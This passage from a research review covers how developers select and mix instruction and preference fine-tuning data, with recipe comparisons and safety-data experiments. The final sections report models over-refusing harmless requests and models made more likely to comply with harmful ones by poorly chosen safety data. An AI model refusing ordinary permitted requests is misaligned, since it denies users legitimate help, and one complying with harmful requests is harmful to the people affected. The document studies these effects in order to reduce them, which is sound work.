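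Telling a hard pair from a wrongly labelled one is difficult even for methods designed to do it. *PLC-DPO* (2026) estimates the probability that each label is wrong. The researchers flipped labels on hard pairs and checked how well these estimates ranked the flipped pairs above the rest, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. With Qwen2.5-7B and an aggressive setting, the score was 0.29 at a 5% noise rate, 0.49 at 20% and 0.59 at 30%. At 5%, the method usually rated the flipped pairs as less likely to be wrong than the untouched ones. A related problem appeared in simulations in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, where methods that assumed some labels were wrong did worse when all of them were right.

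*Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) recommends keeping difficult pairs rather than dropping them. It selects pairs whose two answers get similar scores from a DPO-trained model. On SHP, a set of preferences from Reddit, keeping more than 10% to 15% of the pairs brought little further gain. The gains were in how well the resulting models ranked answers, whereas Gao, Li and colleagues measured the quality of the answers that models wrote.

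The two studies also define difficulty differently. A pair with nearly equal scores has a DPO loss of about 0.69. A pair that the model confidently ranks against the label has a much higher loss and is more likely to be mislabelled or too hard for the model. A developer could therefore drop the pairs with the highest loss and still keep many pairs with close scores.

How a developer trains on preference pairs with similar ratings may matter as much as whether to keep them. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) sorts pairs by the difference between their ratings and trains differently on the close ones. When the researchers swapped the hardest tenth of pairs with the next hardest, the method did about as well as the baselines.

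## How published recipes set size, filtering and mix

Several developers of open models publish their fine-tuning data, and their training sets are hundreds or thousands of times larger than LIMA's 1,000 examples. To filter the data, they mostly check for specific faults, such as wrong answers, unfinished reasoning and leaked test questions, whereas most small studies rank the whole pool and keep the top few per cent.

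### Recent training sets

*Olmo 3* (2025) documents two versions of the Allen Institute for AI's models: Think, which reasons at length before answering, and Instruct, which answers directly. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes a Swiss public project's models, which accept images and audio as well as text. *ZGCM-1* (2026) covers a 7-billion-parameter Chinese model built for mathematics and web research. The table compares these models' text data with Tülu 3's, using the subset sizes in *Parallel Language Models via Variational Decoding* (2026).

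| Model | Examples | Main filters | Mix of types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 | 939,000 | Test questions removed | Mathematics 36%, code 15%, general instructions 8%, precise instructions 3%, other 38% |
| Olmo 3 Think (7B) | 2.27 million | Wrong or unfinished answers, repetition and unsuitable topics removed | Mathematics and science 42%, code 30%, chat and instructions 20%, multilingual 4%, safety 4% |
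| Olmo 3 Instruct | 2.15 million | Same as Think | Puzzles and checkable reasoning 22%, chat and instructions 21%, code 15%, mathematics 13%, tool use 11%, safety 5%, other 14% |
| Apertus 1.5 | 3.71 million | Duplicates, test questions and unverified tool use removed | Multilingual 26%, mathematics and reasoning 26%, code and tools 20%, regional 15%, medical 7%, chat, instructions and safety 6% |
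| ZGCM-1 | 4.92 million | Rule checks, then quality tiers based on a model's grades | General 96.5%, agent tasks 3.5% |

These counts overstate how many different requests the models learned from. The largest source for Olmo 3 Think has 752,997 mathematics examples but only around 50,000 distinct problems, because it repeats each problem up to 16 times with different solutions. The number of passes through the data, or epochs, also varies. The Olmo team trained for two epochs and the ZGCM team for ten, while *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reports the best results after about one and a half.

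### How much the filters removed

None of these reports gives the size of the whole pool, so the overall share kept is unknown. The share kept from individual sources varies widely. The ZGCM team kept 88% of its records of agents fixing software in a working environment (30,014 of 34,269). It kept only 9% of similar records without a working environment (30,000 of 318,115), because nobody could run the code to check whether it worked.

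The share kept also depends on where the count starts. For its reasoning data, the ZGCM team kept 1,307,175 of 2,268,178 candidates. Olmo 3's Think set is exactly the size of that candidate pool without its 290 prompts about the model's identity, so the team probably started from this already filtered set and rejected another 42% of it.

Strict quality scores often apply to only part of a mix. For its Portuguese models, *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) kept only examples that scored 4.5 or more, the same cut-off number as in AlpaGasus, but it exempted general instruction following, which supplied 80% of the final tokens. The *AMALIA Technical Report* (2026), on another Portuguese model, describes drawing a million science and mathematics examples at random from a larger public set, then removing the noisy ones.

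A filter that grades one example at a time cannot detect some faults. In one of the Apertus project's image datasets, 97.6% of the yes-or-no questions had the answer "yes". Even if all those answers are correct, a model might learn to say "yes" without using the image. Xu and colleagues measured the imbalance but not its effect on the model.

In the most direct test of filtering at this scale, the ZGCM team fine-tuned the same base model on three versions of one data pool and averaged each model's scores on six benchmarks. The average was 67.78 with 2.08 million lightly checked examples, 67.98 with 1.83 million after moderate filtering, and 68.83 with 1.15 million after the strictest filtering. The team concludes that quality matters more than volume.

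That conclusion depends on a single benchmark. The score on BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks, rose by 10.1 points from the largest set to the smallest. Without BBH, the average falls from 69.6 to 68.9, and the score on HumanEval+, a programming benchmark, dropped by 6.2 points. The comparison also lacks a baseline of 1.15 million randomly chosen examples. Four of the scores for the lightly checked set appear elsewhere in the report, identical to two decimal places, as results from a "carefully curated" corpus, so the unfiltered baseline may have been cleaner than its label suggests. The test does support the claim that a developer can drop 45% of such a pool and lose little on average, which saves a good deal of computation.

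### What a recipe can show as evidence

A published recipe is good evidence that its choices can work together but weak evidence for any one of them, because developers seldom train a second full-sized model with only that choice changed. The Olmo team, for example, chose its Instruct mix by running experiments on an older model, OLMo 2, with sets of 100,000 to 200,000 examples. The final set is more than ten times larger, and the best proportions may differ at that size.

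Agreement between recipes is also weaker evidence than it seems, because developers reuse each other's data. About four fifths of Olmo 3 Instruct's mathematics examples come from Tülu 3. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) then reused the Olmo 3 Instruct data unchanged for a model with a different architecture, so the similarity in mathematics data across the three recipes mostly reflects one decision.

A recipe can even reflect a mistake. The Apertus team planned to finish both of its models with a short stage of training on the project's published charter of values. The stage seemed to damage the 70-billion-parameter model's mathematics, so the team left it out of that model's release. After the release, they found that inconsistent tokenizer settings between two training runs had caused the damage, so the omission isn't evidence that this kind of training harms large models.

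### Why developers use more than a thousand examples

Published recipes use more than LIMA's thousand examples partly because a general assistant needs many more skills than LIMA's tests measured. The *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026) describes a model small enough to run on a phone, yet its developers sort requests into 1,511 fine-grained categories. A thousand examples couldn't supply one for each. The developers started from public data and generated 116,600 more examples to fill gaps in the model's abilities.

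The Olmo team fine-tuned OLMo 2 on a base mix of 100,000 examples plus up to 100,000 more of one type. The table gives some of the scores, which show how leaving a skill out of the mix affects the model.

| Added to the base mix | Average of eight tests | Chat (AlpacaEval) | Checkable instructions (IFEval) | Mathematics (MATH) | Programming (HumanEval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 29.0 | 5.8 | 61.7 | 6.6 | 23.2 |
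| Real conversations | 30.9 | 19.2 | 59.7 | 6.9 | 23.2 |
| Precise instructions | 30.7 | 5.5 | 74.1 | 7.9 | 14.6 |
| Mathematics | 29.3 | 5.4 | 54.0 | 14.2 | 18.3 |
| Code | 28.7 | 5.8 | 57.3 | 6.9 | 26.8 |
| Safety | 27.0 | 6.8 | 56.0 | 6.5 | 14.0 |

The first four additions each improved the skill they were meant to teach, and most made the model worse at something else. This supports including every type, but the team tested only one amount, so the results don't show how many examples of each type a model needs. The team also didn't try adding 100,000 more examples of the base mix, so longer training may explain some of the changes. In the experiments by Xia and colleagues, 10,000 random examples achieved most of the gain from a pool of up to a million. Coverage is therefore a good reason to use tens of thousands of examples, but a weaker reason to use millions.

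Reasoning and agent tasks account for much of the rest. Mathematics, science and code make up 72% of Olmo 3 Think's examples, and a model has more to learn from long solutions to hard problems than from the tone of a helpful reply. SWE-Master's scores on software repair kept rising as the number of training samples grew into the tens of thousands. But developers may not need so many different examples even for these tasks. Kopiczko and colleagues got better results by repeating a few hundred examples than by training once on a much larger set, a comparison that none of these recipes includes.

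Imitating a stronger model also seems to stop helping eventually. After instruction tuning, the Olmo team fine-tuned the Think model further on reasoning written by the stronger Qwen3 32B, and the model got worse. The team then paired the same kind of answers with poor ones from the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B and trained on the pairs with DPO. For the 7-billion-parameter model, this stage raised the score on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition from 57.6 to 62.7, although the score on the easier MATH test fell from 94.4 to 92.4. The team deliberately left the poor answers unfiltered, because an answer that would be a bad example in instruction tuning can be useful in a preference pair if it is marked as the worse one.

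Later training stages can provide much of the improvement that would otherwise require a larger instruction-tuning set. Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct scored 8.2 on AIME 2025 after instruction tuning, 23.3 after DPO and 57.9 after reinforcement learning. Preference training alone raised the smaller Apertus model's IFEval score from 80.2 to 86.1, about as much as reinforcement learning with a program that checked whether responses followed the instructions.

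But reinforcement learning needs a model that already succeeds some of the time. The usual method compares several attempts at the same problem, and if all of them fail, the model learns nothing from the comparison. Instruction tuning therefore has to get the model to solve some of the hard problems first.

Xu and colleagues tested whether an advantage from fine-tuning lasts through reinforcement learning. They compared an 8-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on text with one fine-tuned on text and images, both with written-out reasoning, then trained each with reinforcement learning on text problems. The model fine-tuned on text and images kept or increased its lead in mathematics and reasoning, but the two converged in following instructions. That model had also received more than twice as many conversations and nearly three times as many updates, and each result comes from one run. On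 this evidence, extra fine-tuning data for reasoning can still help after reinforcement learning, but extra data for following instructions may not.

Comparisons with LIMA are harder still because developers now put instruction data into earlier stages of training. The ZGCM team used about 35 million reasoning examples in the last part of pretraining, seven times as many as in its fine-tuning set. The Olmo team did something similar and found that including instructions and reasoning raised the base model's average score from 48.8 to 50.7, with the total amount of text unchanged.

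### The share of mathematics, code and reasoning

In an early experiment on mixing data types, Dong, Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA models of several sizes on mathematics, code and general chat, separately and together (*How Abilities in Large Language Models are Affected by Supervised Fine-tuning Data Composition*, 2023). Mathematics and code kept improving with more data, while general ability levelled off after about a thousand examples. This reconciles LIMA with the later recipes fairly well, since both can be right about different skills.

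Dong and colleagues found that mixing the three types of data helped when data was scarce but caused conflicts when it was plentiful. They also found that the amount of each type mattered more than the ratio between them. If that holds for current models, a developer who copies a recipe's percentages but uses a tenth of the data shouldn't expect the same balance of skills.

More recent conflicts involve long reasoning. Xu and colleagues trained models on the same prompts and answers, with or without the written-out reasoning. Models trained with the reasoning, and allowed to reason before answering, scored 7 to 18 points higher in mathematics than those trained without it, but 12 to 14 points lower on two tests of following instructions. About a quarter of their reasoning got stuck in repetition without reaching an answer, which explains most of the loss. The ZGCM team also found that too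 large a share of long reasoning made models worse at following instructions, so they reduced that share.

The Apertus team's solution was to include reasoning only where the model needed it:

1. They fine-tuned a preliminary 8-billion-parameter model to answer without reasoning.
2. This model attempted each checkable prompt eight times.
3. If at least one attempt was right, the prompt went into the final set with a direct answer.
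4. If all eight failed, the prompt went in with a checked, written-out solution.

Under this rule, 99% of the instruction-following prompts were included without reasoning, compared with 10% to 40% of the mathematics prompts. The rule sets the share of reasoning separately for each subject, so developers don't have to guess a single share for the whole mix. The report doesn't compare the result with a mix that includes reasoning for the same number of randomly chosen prompts.

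### Small amounts of safety data

Safety examples usually pair a harmful request with a refusal. In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) show that even a very small share of them can have a large effect, for better or worse. They fine-tuned three chat models on seven ordinary tasks, such as school mathematics and translation, adding one safety example for every 100 task examples, or about 70 to 100 safety examples per task. The table shows how often the models gave unsafe answers to harmful requests after this fine-tuning, averaged over the seven tasks.

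| Safety data added | Llama3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 19.1% | 78.8% |
| BeaverTails, random | 59.2% | 50.1% | 88.3% |
| BeaverTails, chosen by DataRx | 13.7% | 12.3% | 62.4% |
| Aegis, random | 7.5% | 13.8% | 37.8% |
| Aegis, chosen by DataRx | 4.3% | 4.6% | 30.0% |

Random examples from Aegis made all three models safer, while random examples from BeaverTails made them less safe. BeaverTails contains harmful answers as well as safe ones, so a random draw probably taught the models to comply with some harmful requests. Bad safety examples made up less than 1% of the whole training set, but they may have been a majority of the examples with harmful requests, and the tests used only harmful requests. The mixture argument therefore explains why they did harm here, although GPT-4o tolerated 10% to 25% wrong answers in other experiments.

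DataRx chooses examples that teach a refusal the model doesn't already give. It uses 100 refusals and 100 harmful answers to find the typical internal activity for each kind of reply. The refusal score $R$ of an answer measures how much closer its activity is to the typical refusal than to the typical harmful answer, averaged over the model's layers. For a request $x$, a safe answer $y_{\text{safe}}$ from the dataset and the model's own answer $y_{\text{model}}$, the example's value is

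$$R(x,y_{\text{safe}})-R(x,y_{\text{model}})$$

If the model already refuses, the two scores are close and the example ranks low. In a simpler test of the same idea, Zhang and colleagues gave every harmful request the same one-sentence refusal. In all three models, training on requests the model had answered unsafely worked better than training on those it had already refused. Since the answers were identical, the choice of requests must explain the difference.

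The comparison with random selection overstates the importance of DataRx's ranking, because DataRx filters for refusals before ranking them. Another method also kept only refusals, but spread them evenly over types of harm without ranking them. With BeaverTails, it reduced Llama3's unsafe answers from 59.2% to 27.9%, more than two thirds of the way to DataRx's 13.7%. With Aegis, the two methods were within two percentage points for Llama3 and Qwen2.5. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from checking that safety examples contain refusals.

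Choosing the longest answers had worked well on Alpaca, but here it raised Llama3's rate of unsafe answers to 53.7%, even with Aegis. Refusals are usually short, so the longest replies to harmful requests are more likely to comply.

### Over-refusal

Too much safety data can cause over-refusal, where a model refuses harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as how to kill a computer process. Zhang and colleagues varied the share of safety data when fine-tuning models on school mathematics. Safer models generally refused more harmless questions. A little Aegis data greatly reduced unsafe answers, but adding more sometimes increased them again. The researchers suggest that the models overfitted to the kinds of harm in the selected examples. With randomly chosen BeaverTails examples, larger shares made the models less safe.

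Published recipes use different shares of safety data. Safety examples make up 4% to 5% of the Olmo 3 sets and only 0.4% of the text data for Apertus 1.5, though both projects also include safety prompts in later stages. The share is also a poor predictor of safety scores. After instruction tuning, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think scored 65.8 on the team's safety tests and Instruct scored 89.5, even though their safety shares were 4% and 5% and their prompts came from the same three sources. Think's training answers came from a different model and included long reasoning, which may matter more than one percentage point of data.

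Developers also try to limit over-refusal by correcting or removing examples. The Apertus team started with a public safety set and found that its answers included refusals of harmless requests and, occasionally, harmful replies to dangerous ones. They kept the prompts, had one model write new answers and used another to check them. The ZGCM team filters refusals separately from the rest of its data and removes those that turn down reasonable requests. A general quality filter could easily miss these, because a polite, well-written refusal looks like a good answer unless the grader checks whether the request should have been refused.
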